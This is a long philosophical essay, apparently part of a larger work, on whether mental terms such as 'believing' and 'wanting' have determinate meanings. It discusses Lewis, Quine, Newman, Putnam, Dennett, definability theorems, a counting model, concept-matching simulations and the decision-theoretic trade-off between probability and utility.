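*Radical Interpretation PS*, a postscript on how to work out what a man called Karl believes and means, has a similar rule. If the best interpretations of Karl are equally good but conflict, his attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that those interpretations conflict. The later Lewis thus accepts indeterminacy in Quine's strict sense wherever there are such ties. He and Quine can still disagree about how often ties occur and how much the tied interpretations differ.

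### One creature, two readings

Ties are easy to construct. Imagine a creature, something like a dog, with four kinds of internal state: records, drives, commands and plans. Its drives come from its own body, as when it lacks water. Its commands come from its owner, as when she tells it to fetch the newspaper. The states work as follows:

- Perceiving that p tends to cause a record that p.
- A drive towards q and a record that A brings about q tend together to cause a plan to do A.
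- A command towards q and a record that A brings about q tend together to cause a plan to do A.
- A plan to do A tends to cause doing A.

The toy theory now has at least two readings. On both, "believing" names the record state and "intending" names the plan state, but "wanting" can name either the drive state or the command state. All three clauses are true either way, because no clause restricts where wants come from.

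The readings disagree about particular cases. When the creature is fed and rested and fetches the newspaper because its owner told it to, it wants to fetch the newspaper if "wanting" names the command state, but not if "wanting" names the drive state. A biologist who knew every detail of the creature's insides could not use the toy theory to decide between these descriptions, so the case is one of indeterminacy and not of missing evidence. The example involves only ordinary states and real causes, and a similar disagreement comes up between people when a guest who came to dinner out of duty is told that he must have wanted to come or he would have stayed at home.

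Real common-sense psychology has many more clauses, but not all of them help decide between the two readings. Stephen Stich describes one in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*. If Sven wants to visit New Zealand and believes that he needs a visa to go, he will typically come to want a visa. If the creature's commands for ends also produce commands for the means, this clause is true on both readings. A clause that getting what one wants tends to bring pleasure would distinguish the readings, provided the creature enjoys water and takes no pleasure in newspapers.

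Lewis himself found a much worse tie in *Naming the Colours*. One might define red as the surface property that typically causes experiences of red, and an experience of red as the inner state that red things typically cause. Applying the method then means looking for a surface property and an inner state that are related in this way. Red and the experience of red fit, but so do green and the experience of green, and every other colour and its experience. These causal relations are real, but they don't distinguish one colour from another, and defining more colour names in the same way makes the problem worse.

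### Readings made by rearrangement

Three other results produce alternative readings for almost any theory by rearranging a reading that works, so they don't require finding a rival state like the creature's commands.

The earliest of these arguments came from the mathematician M. H. A. Newman. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that people can know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that knowing only this would amount to knowing almost nothing.

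Newman first explained that two collections, each with its own relation, have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of the first are related exactly when their partners in the second are. For example, if four people each know exactly two of the others, they have the same structure as four dots joined by lines in a ring.

Someone might claim only that four particular things stand in some relation with this ring structure. If the things are a teapot, a bicycle, a violin and the moon, one such relation holds between the teapot and the bicycle, the bicycle and the violin, the violin and the moon, and the moon and the teapot, and between no other pairs. In Russell's logic any such list of pairs counts as a relation, so the claim is true of these four things, and it would be true of any other four.

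Newman's result depends on three conditions. The claim must specify only the relation's structure, any list of pairs (or triples, and so on) must count as a relation, and the collection must have the right number of members. If the claim doesn't limit how many things there are, the collection only needs to be large enough. The Ramsey sentence of the toy theory fails the first condition because it still contains "perceiving", "tends to cause" and "doing". Replacing those words with variables too would make the sentence true of the pebbles on a beach.

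Newman anticipated the reply that a list of pairs is not a "real" relation. He took four objects and named one with a Roman letter and the other three with Greek letters. The first object is then related to each of the others by having a name from a different alphabet, which is a trivial relation but more than a list of pairs. To exclude such relations, Russell would have to insist that the one he had in mind was important, and Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations if all one knows about them is which things they connect. He concluded that Russell had to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation between unperceived events, such as their being causally next to each other.

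*The Implicit Definition of Theoretical Terms* (Winnie, 1967) concerns theories that introduce new words alongside old ones, the kind Lewis had in mind. Lewis describes its result as a proof that scientific theories cannot have a unique realization, and he accepts the proof. But the proof depends on letting some old words change their meaning. These words must still apply to observable things as they ordinarily do, but they can apply differently to the hidden things that the theory introduces. For example, "bigger than" would have to hold between the same tables and chairs as before, but it could hold between different particles.

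The creature shows how such a rearrangement works. If we swap its records and drives, so that "believing" names the drive state and "wanting" names the record state, the first clause seems plainly false, because perceiving rain doesn't cause a drive for rain. We can make the clause true by giving "tends to cause" a new meaning, which we could call swap-causing. One thing swap-causes another if the first would tend to cause the second after we exchange "record" and "drive" throughout their descriptions. Perceiving that p swap-causes a drive towards p, because perceiving that p causes a record that p. The other two clauses also come out true. Swap-causing is the same as causing wherever no hidden states are involved, as between what the creature perceives and what it does.

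Lewis denies that this gives a second realization, because in his method the old words keep their meanings everywhere. He adds that Winnie's proof would yield several realizations in his sense only if the theory had no "mixed" terms, which are old words that apply to hidden things as well as familiar ones. Without mixed terms, keeping the old words fixed would not constrain the hidden things. Lewis thinks mixed terms are everywhere. "Tends to cause" is one, since it connects perceptions and actions with the states between them.

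Quine's proxy functions extend the manoeuvre to the whole of language. A proxy function assigns a different stand-in to each thing. If every name now refers to the stand-in for its old bearer, and every predicate is true of the stand-ins for the things it used to be true of, then every sentence keeps its truth value. Paul's reinterpretation of Peter's talk about dogs and classes was an example.

*Quine, Ontology, and Physicalism* (Janssen-Lauret, 2019) explains why Quine thought no evidence could count against such a change. In Quine's account, observation bears on whole sentences like "Dog" before anyone has divided them into words for objects and words for what is true of those objects. Observation settles which law-like patterns hold, but different collections of objects can fit the same patterns.

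| Result | What keeps its ordinary meaning | What can vary | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newman's | Logical and mathematical words | The relation, which can be any list of pairs | Enough things exist |
| Winnie's | Old words, as applied to observable things | New words, and old words as applied to hidden things | For a tie in Lewis's sense, no mixed terms |
| Quine's proxy functions | Logical words, and whole sentences' links to observation | What every name and predicate applies to | One stand-in for each thing, with no sharing |

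Proxy functions work on "rabbit", "rain" and "electron" as well as they work on "believes". Quine did not think this discredited talk of rabbits, because he cared about a theory's structure and not about which objects filled the places in it. Someone who thinks mental terms are worse off than "rain" therefore needs a different argument.

### Three ways to rule readings out

Most people's first objection is that swap-causing isn't causing. One can therefore require the relations in the theory to be causal, not merely to have the right structure. This rules out the pebbles, since no pebble causes another to open an umbrella, and it rules out the exchange of records and drives. Newman would not object to this requirement, because he concluded that Russell needed to know some relation directly, and gave causation as his example. But the creature's drives and commands both really cause its plans,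 so the requirement does not decide between them.

Lewis's own definitions also have a loophole. He wanted to allow for a madman whose pain has the wrong causes and effects, so he defined a mental state by the role it typically plays in a population. *Of Mice and Madmen* points out that one can then swap the states of particular individuals without changing what is typical. For example, one could pick out a state that consists of having a drive in Fred's case and a record in everyone else's. Among millions of people, this state typically does what believing does, so it fits the definition of belief, and Fred's thirsts count as beliefs. Despite this problem, *Of Mice and Madmen* still ranks definitions of this kind among the best available.

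Another restriction keeps some terms tied to things people can observe. In the toy theory, these terms are "perceiving" at one end and "doing" at the other. The second tie is less secure than it looks, because words for actions often presuppose beliefs and desires. For example, nobody can kick a ball to a teammate without knowing something about teammates. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis suggests removing the mental part by saying only that the player's body moved in such a way that, if there had been a ball in front of her and a teammate a suitable distance off, the ball would have gone within the teammate's reach. But a mindless contraption with a foot, thrashing about in space, could also satisfy that description.

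The colour words lacked such ties. A person can start by learning that red is the colour of pillar boxes, or of blood, and work out other colours from there. But Lewis worried that speakers don't share the examples. Pillar boxes are green in Ballybunion, and supporters of one sport may not know what the players of another wear. Everyone knows the colours of blood and well-watered leaves, but he thought it partly luck that such examples exist. The same concern applies to "anxiety", since one child may learn the word from an anxious face and another from a threatening situation. People seem to manage with different examples as long as they come to apply the word to much the same cases.

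The ties also fix the meanings of some words more than others. In the toy theory, believing is linked directly to perceiving, and intending is linked directly to doing. Wanting has no such link of its own, and "wanting" was the word that turned out to have two readings.

*Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms* finds two accounts in Lewis's work of how words get their meanings. In one, the meanings come from theoretical roles. In the other, they come from conventions of use, such as the convention of saying "it's raining" when it is raining. The account by use could explain how the old words, which the method takes for granted, got their meanings, and it is close to Quine's own view of how children first learn to talk.

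Lewis's third restriction concerns the states themselves. Following a suggestion by G. H. Merrill, Lewis proposed that some things and classes are better candidates for what a word refers to, because they correspond to real similarities in nature. Silver things form a better class than metal things, and both are far better than an arbitrary collection. Lewis's example of a bad candidate is the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A good interpretation balances making people's theories true against giving their words natural things to refer to.

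Even simple cases have an enormous number of unnatural candidates. *Reduction of Mind* describes a grid of a million spots, each light or dark, which allows 2 to the power of a million pictures. Any set of pictures counts as a property that a picture may have, so the number of properties is 2 raised to that number. Almost all of them are what Lewis calls gerrymandered, meaning that the things they apply to have nothing in common. The state that is a record in everyone but Fred is gerrymandered in this sense, and so is swap-causing.

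For Lewis, the most natural properties are the fundamental ones of physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from these. This resembles Quine's demand that a mental state have a reasonably short physiological description, and it has the same weakness, because nobody has said how long is too long. It also doesn't rule out every reading that bothered Quine. Lewis admits that undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less natural than rabbits, if at all, and the creature's drives and commands are equally natural.

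### Putnam's rejoinder

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued from the late 1970s that no such restriction can work. In Lewis's reconstruction, the argument starts from the question of what gives a whole language its meaning, so there are no words that are already understood to rely on. If the only requirement is that people's total theory come out true, countless interpretations meet it, unless the theory is inconsistent or the world contains too few things.

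Putnam argues that we can't settle what words refer to by adding that they must refer to things that cause their use, or to natural things. He says this is just more theory, because it adds sentences containing the words "cause" and "natural", and an interpretation can make those sentences true as easily as the others.

Swap-causing shows why this reply is so annoying. Someone might object, "By 'cause' I mean causing, not swap-causing." But on the rearranged reading, "cause" in that sentence also refers to swap-causing, and we can reinterpret "swap-causing" so that the sentence remains true. We can reinterpret any other objection in the same way.

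Lewis answers that the restriction is a condition that an interpretation must meet, not a sentence that must come out true. If words can refer only to natural things, then an interpretation that assigns gerrymandered things to them is wrong, however many sentences about naturalness it makes true. He concedes that a defender of this view can never win the argument on Putnam's terms, since the defender has to use words and Putnam can always ask what they refer to. But he observes that the defender's account of reference may still be correct.

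Lewis seems right that if a fact about causation or similarity limits what words refer to, it does so without anyone first having to describe it in uninterpretable words. But he doesn't show that naturalness is the limit. He is confident that there is some limit because he finds Putnam's conclusion incredible, and he offers naturalness as a good candidate. That gives readers who find the conclusion less incredible, as Quine might have, little reason to change their minds.

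Putnam's rejoinder, however, applies too widely to help with the dispute about mental terms. Quine contrasted mental terms with words that have good observable criteria. If "rain" and "cause" have no settled meaning either, the contrast disappears, and so does the complaint that mental terms are worse off than other words.

### Ties between ordinary states

Newman's pebbles, swap-causing, Paul's classes and Fred's beliefs are all examples that rely on relations or states nobody would recognise as a kind of thing. Someone who rules out such relations and states, and uses "causes" in its usual sense, can disregard these examples when asking what "believes" refers to. Quine's rabbit parts are harder to dismiss, but they concern what a belief is about, not which state counts as believing.

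The creature's two readings are still tied, and such ties are a real threat to ordinary mental terms. How serious the threat is depends on how different the tied states are. Suppose the creature stores everything it perceives in a brief record, which it copies a second later into a lasting one. Its plans draw only on the lasting record. Both kinds of record satisfy the toy theory, because the brief record normally leads to the lasting one and so to the plan. The creature nearly always has both records or will within a second. The two readings conflict only when the copying fails, and then there may be no answer to whether the creature briefly believed that the bone was under the bush.

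That is close to the harmless vagueness of "mountain", and a biologist who needed an answer could stipulate one. Papineau (1996) argues that definitions of theoretical terms are often imprecise in ways that don't matter, because the imprecision doesn't normally affect what the terms refer to. The case of the two records is only slightly worse.

Drives and commands differ more, because they have different origins and could pull the creature in opposite directions. If they did, the creature would be doing what it wants on one reading of "wanting" and acting against its wants on the other. By Lewis's late rule, "wanting" might therefore fail to refer, or it might be indeterminate whether it refers. People who use the word for both duty and desire have in effect chosen a broader state that covers both. That state is less natural than either, though much more natural than Fred's.

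The toy theory can also settle some cases that look indeterminate from behaviour alone. Ana, the engineer, may believe her bridge is safe or only hope it is. Hope combined with a decision to act on it could lead to the same plans as belief. But perceiving that p doesn't typically cause hoping that p, so only belief satisfies the first clause. If Ana's brain has distinct states for the two, there may be a fact about which one she is in, even if nobody could tell from watching her drive.

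Lewis's account can allow for beliefs that have almost no bearing on action, such as the belief that the author of the *Iliad* was blind. Lewis identifies believing by what it typically does, and he allows that a completely paralysed person can have a rich mental life. If one kind of state guides people in catching trains and crossing bridges, a student could be in that same kind of state about the poet's blindness, even if it never affected what he did.

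Quine doubts that people who share a belief also share a neural state, but Lewis has a general reason to expect them to have some feature in common. People manage to keep track of one another's mental states, and finite creatures could not do so if those states were hopelessly miscellaneous. This is a good argument about beliefs concerning late trains, where people can compare what someone believes with what he does. It is much weaker for beliefs about Homer's eyesight, because people have little evidence of those beliefs except what the believer says.

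## Whether indeterminacy grows with the vocabulary

The creature with drives and commands shows that even three mental terms can have two readings. Quine claims that indeterminacy continues to "mount" as people add more terms. He compares the ties between mental terms and the physical world to anchor lines, which lose control when they get too long. A relation-only term has no tie of its own to the physical world.

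In 1991 the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum made nearly the opposite claim about Cyc, an enormous database of common-sense facts. They said that the problem of meaning "gets easier, not harder" as the database grows (quoted in Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002, *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*). They thought that even if every name in it were replaced with a label like G001, someone could still use ordinary knowledge of the world to work out what each label stood for.

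Whether new words make meaning less definite depends on what one counts and on how many connections the words have.

### Three measures of indeterminacy

One can measure indeterminacy by counting the complete readings of a vocabulary, by counting the states that a single term names on at least one reading, or by finding the share of attributions, such as "the creature wants to fetch the newspaper", on which the readings disagree.

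The creature can be interpreted in two ways because "wanting" could refer to either drives or commands, while "believing" and "intending" have only one candidate each. Both interpretations give it the same beliefs but differ on some of its wants.

Suppose people now introduce "pleased" by saying that getting what one wants tends to cause a further state, being pleased. They say nothing else about it, so "pleased" is a relation-only term. What it does to the three measures depends on what goes on inside the creature:

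- The creature feels relief when it satisfies a drive, and feels nothing special when it obeys a command. Only the drive reading makes the new statement true, so one reading is left.
- The creature feels relief when it satisfies a drive and a glow when it obeys a command. There are still two readings, but "pleased" now has two candidates as well, and the readings disagree about more attributions than before.
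- Satisfying a drive and obeying a command both cause a brief thrill and then a lasting calm. "Wanting" can name either of two states, and so can "pleased", which makes four readings.

Quine's claim fits the last case best. In the first case, however, a word without any criterion removes an indeterminacy in an older word. Quine describes the order in which people learn the words, where the new word depends on the old one. But once people accept a statement that contains both words, that statement restricts what either can name.

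If a reading has to make every accepted statement true, new words can never add candidate meanings for old ones. A reading of the larger vocabulary must still make all the old statements true, so it contains a reading of the smaller vocabulary. If indeterminacy grows, it must grow in the meanings of the new words.

The proviso matters because Lewis required only that most of the platitudes hold. A reading that satisfies only one of the toy theory's three clauses fails this standard. But if people add four clauses about new words and the reading satisfies all four, it satisfies five of the seven and passes. Under such a lenient standard, adding new words can readmit readings of the old words that had been ruled out. One could prevent this by requiring most of the clauses about each word to hold, not just most of the clauses overall.

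The number of complete readings is the least informative of the three measures. If ten words have two candidates each, and the choice for one word doesn't restrict the choice for any other, there are 1,024 complete readings. But each word still has only two candidates, as "wanting" did when there were only two readings.

Widespread disagreement between readings can also be less serious than it looks, because two readings can disagree about every sentence and still carry the same information. Bostrom (1995) gives an example in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, where he uses it to show that usefulness is a poor test of whether a translation is correct. He imagines a computer program that translates German into English as well as a skilled human translator, except that it puts "It is not the case that" in front of every sentence. Every sentence of its output contradicts the human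 translation, but a secretary could recover that translation by deleting the prefix. No such rule converts one reading of the creature into the other, because we cannot tell whether it is thirsty from what its owner has told it to do.

Bostrom also distinguishes radical differences between interpretations from differences in fine detail. He thinks the indeterminacy of translation is a matter of degree, and probably not very high. His view is about translating sentences, so it doesn't settle how indeterminate mental terms are. But if indeterminacy comes in degrees, the share of disputed attributions is a better guide to its degree than the number of readings, as long as one discounts disagreements that a simple rule would remove.

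### When a new word adds nothing

Some relation-only words add no readings, because earlier words define them. Suppose we define being ambivalent about something as both wanting it and wanting to avoid it. Any reading that assigns a state to "wanting" then also determines what "ambivalent" refers to, so the creature still has two readings after we introduce the word.

The new word inherits the indeterminacy of the old one. Suppose the creature has a drive to go to the pond for water and a drive to avoid it because a fierce dog is there. The creature is ambivalent on the drive reading but not on the command reading, since its owner has told it nothing about the pond. According to Premise 4, relations pass on any indeterminacy in the earlier terms and add more, but definitions only pass it on.

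A set of statements can define a word even if no single one of them looks like a definition. Consider three statements about being indifferent:

1. Nobody is indifferent to what she wants.
2. Nobody is indifferent to what she wants to avoid.
3. Everybody is indifferent to anything that she neither wants nor wants to avoid.

Together they imply that being indifferent to something is the same as neither wanting it nor wanting to avoid it.

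In 1900 the Italian mathematician Alessandro Padoa described a way to show that no such definition exists. The method is to find two interpretations that make all the accepted statements true and agree about every other word, but disagree about the word in question. If two such interpretations exist, the other words don't define it, because a definition would make the interpretations agree about that word too.

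"Hoping" is an example. Suppose people accept only that anyone who hopes for a thing wants it and believes it possible. Ben wants his team to win and believes that it can. On one interpretation he hopes for a win, and on another he doesn't, although the two agree about everything he wants and believes. The accepted statement is true on both, so "wanting" and "believing" don't define "hoping". There is no such pair of interpretations for "indifferent", because any two that agree about who wants what and who wants to avoid what must also agree about who is indifferent.

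The Dutch logician Evert Beth proved the converse in 1953. If there are no two interpretations of this kind, the accepted statements imply an explicit definition of the word. Beth's theorem holds for theories in first-order logic, which can generalise about things ("everybody", "something") but not about their properties.

The theorem seems to support Quine's view, because every relation-only term is either definable, and so adds nothing, or undefinable, in which case two interpretations agree about everything else and disagree about that term. But undefinability doesn't imply indeterminacy in Quine's sense, for two reasons.

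Padoa's method compares interpretations in any possible situation, whereas Quine's claim is about the actual one. "X" still names Plum if only one trio fits the detective's story in the actual household, even if two trios might have fitted it in some other household. Likewise, a mental term could be undefinable even if it has only one candidate in actual human beings.

The method also allows a word to apply to any collection of cases, even a gerrymandered one like the state that is a drive in Fred and a record in everyone else. There may be only one natural state that people are in when they want something, believe it possible and look forward to it. Ben would then either be in that state or not, and the interpretation that got him wrong would assign "hoping" to an arbitrary collection of cases. The theorem identifies words that can't add readings, but it doesn't imply that the remaining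 words do.

### A counting model

A simple model shows how the number of readings could change as a vocabulary grows. Suppose there are n terms with k candidate states each, and exactly one correct way to assign the states. That leaves kⁿ − 1 wrong assignments. Suppose also that people accept m statements relating the terms, and that each wrong assignment makes any given statement true with probability q, independently of the others. On average, the number of wrong assignments that make all the statements true is

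(kⁿ − 1) × qᵐ.

The numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones for any mental vocabulary. With three candidates per term and q = 1/2, the average number of wrong readings is as follows:

| Terms | One relation per term | Two relations per term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 58 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 0.003 |
| 40 | 11 million | 0.00001 |

Each new term triples the number of assignments, and each new relation halves the number that remain. Adding a term with one relation therefore multiplies the number of wrong readings by about 1.5, while adding a term with two relations multiplies it by about 0.75. As the vocabulary grows, the number of wrong readings increases if there are fewer than log₂ 3 (about 1.58) relations per term and shrinks toward zero if there are more.

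The threshold depends heavily on how easily a wrong assignment can satisfy the relations. If a wrong assignment satisfies each statement nine times out of ten, a vocabulary needs more than ten relations per term. This is a concern for mental terms because statements about what people "tend" to do are easy to satisfy. The creature's commands, for example, satisfied every clause about wanting.

Even in the column that favours Quine, only one of the three measures increases with the size of the vocabulary. The average number of wrong readings rises from 58 with ten terms to 3,325 with twenty. No term ever has more than three candidates, because the model allows only three, and a typical wrong reading assigns the wrong state to about two thirds of the terms at either size.

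The column with two relations per term is too optimistic because of a less obvious weakness in the model. In the model, a reading that is wrong about one term is as easy to rule out as a reading that is wrong about all of them. In practice, a statement about hoping and wanting can't rule out a reading that is wrong only about regret.

Suppose each relation connects just two terms. With twenty terms and forty relations, each term appears in four relations on average, and we can assume it appears in exactly four. A reading that is wrong about a single term can conflict with only those four relations, and it has a one in sixteen chance of fitting them all. Each of the twenty terms has two wrong states, so there are forty such readings, and on average 2.5 of them fit every relation. The simple model predicted only 0.003 wrong readings in total.

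With forty terms the figure doubles to 5, so the number of wrong readings now grows with the vocabulary even at two relations per term. It grows faster when we include readings that are wrong about several terms. If "hoping" and "regretting" can each be assigned a wrong state, and no statement connects them, one reading can be wrong about both.

This revision supports Quine's view of the number of complete readings, but not his view of how indeterminate each word is. Whatever the size of the vocabulary, there is on average one such alternative for every eight terms. The average falls only if people connect each word to more of the others. A new word therefore makes the old ones less indeterminate if people relate it to several of them, but has little effect if they learn it from one old word and never connect it to any others.

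### Symmetries

The assumption that the tests are independent can also fail completely. An interpretation built with one of Quine's proxy functions passes every test, so q is 1 and adding more sentences never rules it out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Donald Davidson, in which "Rome" refers to an area a hundred miles south of Rome and the reference of every other word is shifted in the same way.

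Davidson thought this kind of indeterminacy was harmless, and compared choosing between such interpretations to choosing between Fahrenheit and centigrade. The comparison seems apt because a fixed rule leads from one interpretation to the other, as it does from Bostrom's odd program to the human translator.

Symmetries of a more ordinary kind can be broken, but adding words doesn't always break them. Suppose people introduce "thirst" and "hunger" only by saying that both are drives, that both get stronger until satisfied, and that a person can have both at once. Exchanging the two words leaves all these statements true. Adding "parched" for extreme thirst and "famished" for extreme hunger doesn't help, because we can exchange those words too. Adding a thousand such pairs would still leave the exchanged reading possible.

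A single statement that treats the two drives differently is enough to remove the indeterminacy. If people add the true statement that thirst gets stronger faster than hunger, then "thirst" can no longer name hunger, and "parched" can no longer name extreme hunger. The new statement need not mention anything observable. Whether it removes the indeterminacy depends on whether it distinguishes between the states that the rival readings swap, not on how many other statements there are.

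### Dennett's crossword

Daniel Dennett used crosswords to argue that Quine's indeterminacy hardly ever occurs in practice. *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett* (2013), a page of excerpts from one of his books, includes the principle behind the argument, which he calls the cryptographer's maxim. It holds that anyone who finds one solution to a puzzle has found the only solution, except in special circumstances. Dennett accepts that some puzzles have two solutions, and that if two interpretations of a person survived every test, no deeper fact would make one of them right. He thinks it extremely unlikely that two would survive, because an interpretation has to satisfy so many independent constraints.

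Adding entries to a crossword can reduce the number of possible solutions. The clue "Common pet (3)" has at least two answers, "cat" and "dog". If its answer must end with the first letter of "green", the answer to "Colour of grass (5)", then the pet has to be "dog". If the clues don't cross and each has two answers, every new clue doubles the number of ways to complete the list.

A relation-only term is like a crossword entry that has no clue. If every letter of the entry also belongs to another entry, those other entries determine it completely, as earlier words determine the meaning of "ambivalent". The entry may also help the solver with the others, because its letters have to make a word. But if only one of its five letters crosses another entry, hundreds of words will fit.

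Dennett's argument assumes a vocabulary in which most words are connected to many others. Quine's sentence suggests one in which each new word depends on a few earlier words and no later word depends on it. Ordinary mental vocabulary contains words of both kinds. People say a great deal about regret: that one regrets only what one believes happened, that one wishes it had not, and that regret leads to apologies and changes what one intends to do next time. They say little about being wistful, except that a wistful person thinks fondly of something she would like but does not expect to have. Quine's claim is quite plausible for "wistful" but much less so for "regret".

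The cryptographer's maxim supports Dennett less than it appears to. A simple cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but around thirty letters of coded English are normally enough to leave only one sensible solution. A longer message adds tests of the key without adding unknowns, because the alphabet has twenty-six letters however long the message is. A new mental term, however, adds at least one unknown as well as at least one test. The maxim therefore gives a better reason to expect few readings when people accept many statements in a fixed vocabulary than when they keep adding words.

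Most of the constraints that Dennett mentions are also facts about people rather than relations between words. People have complicated brains, their bodies interact with the world at countless points, and evolution and their own lives have shaped them. Dennett agrees with the American philosopher Ruth Millikan that these facts make it extremely unlikely that two radically different interpretations of a person would be equally good. The facts hold whether her language has five mental terms or five hundred, so they could make her beliefs definite even if new words do not make mental vocabulary more definite.

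Dennett and Quine therefore disagree less than the crossword suggests. Dennett denies that people have meanings in their heads that would settle a tie, and says that any facts that do settle an interpretation are "shallow" ones, meaning further facts about behaviour and dispositions. He and Quine differ mainly over how often ties occur, and Dennett's confidence on that point varied. In a 2018 remark quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that one interpretation sometimes turns out to be substantially better in the end, but that we shouldn't count on it.

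### Matching two systems of concepts

Goldstone and Rogosky tested the effect of size. They were answering an objection by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore to the view that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Two people never have exactly the same beliefs, so on this view they might never share a concept. For example, if Joan thinks that mushrooms grow from spores and John thinks that they grow from seeds, they wouldn't both have the concept of a mushroom.

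Goldstone and Rogosky replied that two concepts can correspond without being identical, and wrote a program to find the correspondences. It knows nothing about a concept except how similar it is to the other concepts in the same system, which it represents as a set of distances. The program works in four steps:

1. It considers every possible pair made up of one concept from each system, and gives each pair a strength of about 0.5, with slight random differences.
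2. It strengthens a pair when its two members are at similar distances from other concepts, and it gives most weight to those concepts that already seem to match.
3. It weakens pairs that compete for the same concept.
4. After thousands of rounds, it treats every pair with a strength above 0.55 as a match.

To test the program, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random on a plane to serve as the concepts of one system. They copied the points to make the second system and moved each copy slightly, to imitate the differences between two people. Then they checked whether the program paired each point with its own copy. They ran the test a thousand times for each combination of number of points and amount of movement.

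With noise of 0.3 percent, the program matched every point correctly in fewer than half the runs when each system had three points, in 74 percent with five points, and in 92 percent with fifteen. Larger systems were easier to match, even though the number of possible pairings rises from six with three points to more than a trillion with fifteen.

The counting model helps to explain this. Three points have three distances between them, or one per point, while fifteen points have 105, or seven per point. The program uses all of these distances, so each new point is related to every earlier one, which makes the structure even denser than a crossword. The result supports Lenat and Feigenbaum for vocabularies in which every word is related to every other, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a chain.

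The advantage of size also depended on precise distances. With noise of 0.6 percent, the program matched every point correctly in 23 percent of runs with three points and 17 percent with fifteen. The larger systems still provided far more information, since random guessing would succeed 17 percent of the time with three points and less than once in a trillion times with fifteen. Common-sense statements about the mind are much less precise than even these noisy distances.

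Goldstone and Rogosky also showed that indirect relations can break apparent ties. In one system of five points, two of the points had exactly the same four distances to the others, in a different order. The program still matched both correctly every time, because it could first distinguish the other points and then use them to separate these two. This would have failed if the whole pattern had been symmetrical. Four points at the corners of a square can be matched with a copy in eight ways that preserve every distance, and adding a fifth point at the centre rules out none of them. Random points almost never form such a pattern, so the systems in the experiment were very unlikely to have this kind of indeterminacy, which is the hardest to remove.

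The experiment most relevant to premise 4 gave the program an outside hint about a single pair. Without the hint, the program correctly matched 31 percent of the points in systems of fifteen with 0.6 percent noise. Guaranteeing that one pair alone could have raised the figure to at most 35.6 percent, but the hint raised it much further. The benefit beyond the hinted pair was generally greater in larger systems.

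Such a hint works much like a criterion. If mental terms have enough relations to one another, a criterion for one could help settle the others, including those without criteria of their own. Quine's image of separate anchor lines leaves out this possibility. In another simulation, with ten points in each system, relations within the systems were more useful than outside information about each point, but using both worked best.

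These simulations used points rather than words, and the points were related only by similarity. Mental terms are related in more varied ways, since wanting helps to cause intending, and hoping requires believing something possible. Feng, Goldstone and Menkov (2005), in *A graph matching algorithm and its application to conceptual system translation*, extended the program to handle several types of relation, including directed ones such as causing. Their version also uses the fact that in many systems most concepts are not directly connected to each other, which is closer to the structure of an ordinary vocabulary.

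However well such programs work, matching two systems does not connect either of them to the world. Goldstone and Rogosky acknowledge that their program can find that Joan's concept of a mushroom corresponds to John's, but not what either concept corresponds to in the world. Suppose an English owner and a French owner describe the creature in their own languages. A program could match "wanting" with "vouloir" perfectly, because the two words have the same relations to the other words in their languages. But "wanting" could still name either drives or commands, and so could "vouloir". Requiring both words to name the same state rules out two of the four combinations, but doesn't help to choose between the other two.

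Goldstone and Rogosky suggest extending the method to match concepts with physically measurable things. For mental terms, one system would consist of words and the statements that relate them, and the other of inner states and their causal relations. This would amount to searching for one of Lewis's realizations by computer. Researchers would first need a list of candidate states and a good account of how those states affect one another. A successful match would assign states to words, which matching English with French cannot do. But the creature's drives and commands would still match "wanting" equally well, unless some statement about wanting was true only of the drives or only of the commands.

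## Attributing beliefs and desires together from behaviour

A computer could match mental terms with inner states only if someone first gave it a list of the states. People who interpret one another have no such list, so they work from what others say and do. But an action alone never reveals a belief or a desire. A woman who leaves home with an umbrella may think that rain is likely, or she may think it unlikely and hate getting wet. Anyone who wants to infer her beliefs from her actions must assume something about her desires, and vice versa.

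Asking a person what she believes or wants helps only if the listener understands her answer. Suppose she says "Es regnet" to an interpreter who knows no German. If he knew either what she believed about the weather or what the words meant, he could work out the other, but he starts out knowing neither. He has to work out together what she believes, what she wants and what her words mean, and more than one combination may fit everything she does.

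### The umbrella

Decision theorists represent how strongly a person believes something as a probability, and how much she values an outcome as a number called its utility. They usually assume that a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the woman thinks the chance of rain is 1/4. Getting wet would lower her utility by 12 units, and carrying an umbrella on a dry day would lower it by 2. The expected advantage of taking the umbrella is then (1/4 × 12) − (3/4 × 2) = 1.5, so she takes it. Suppose instead that she thinks the chance of rain is 1/2, that getting wet would lower her utility by 6, and that carrying the umbrella on a dry day would lower it by 3. The expected advantage is then (1/2 × 6) − (1/2 × 3) = 1.5 again.

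The two readings agree because her choice depends only on each state's probability multiplied by what is at stake in it. We can multiply the probability of a state by any positive number, as long as we divide everything at stake in that state by the same number. The only other condition is that the new probabilities add up to 1. In symbols, if p gives her probabilities and u(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s, then for any other probabilities q that give every state some chance,

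Σ p(s) u(a, s) = Σ q(s) [p(s)/q(s)] u(a, s).

This holds for every action at once, so watching her choose between boots and sandals, or between a taxi and a walk, would not distinguish between the readings either. She could even be 90 percent sure of rain, if getting wet has a disutility of 3⅓ for her and carrying an umbrella in the sun has a disutility of 15.

Watching how she responds to evidence doesn't help to decide between the two readings. Suppose she sees dark clouds, which are three times as likely before rain as before a dry day. Her probability of rain should rise from 1/4 to 1/2 on the first reading, and from 1/2 to 3/4 on the second. The advantage of the umbrella becomes 5 on the first reading and 3.75 on the second. These differ only by a factor that applies equally to all her options, so both readings still predict the same choices.

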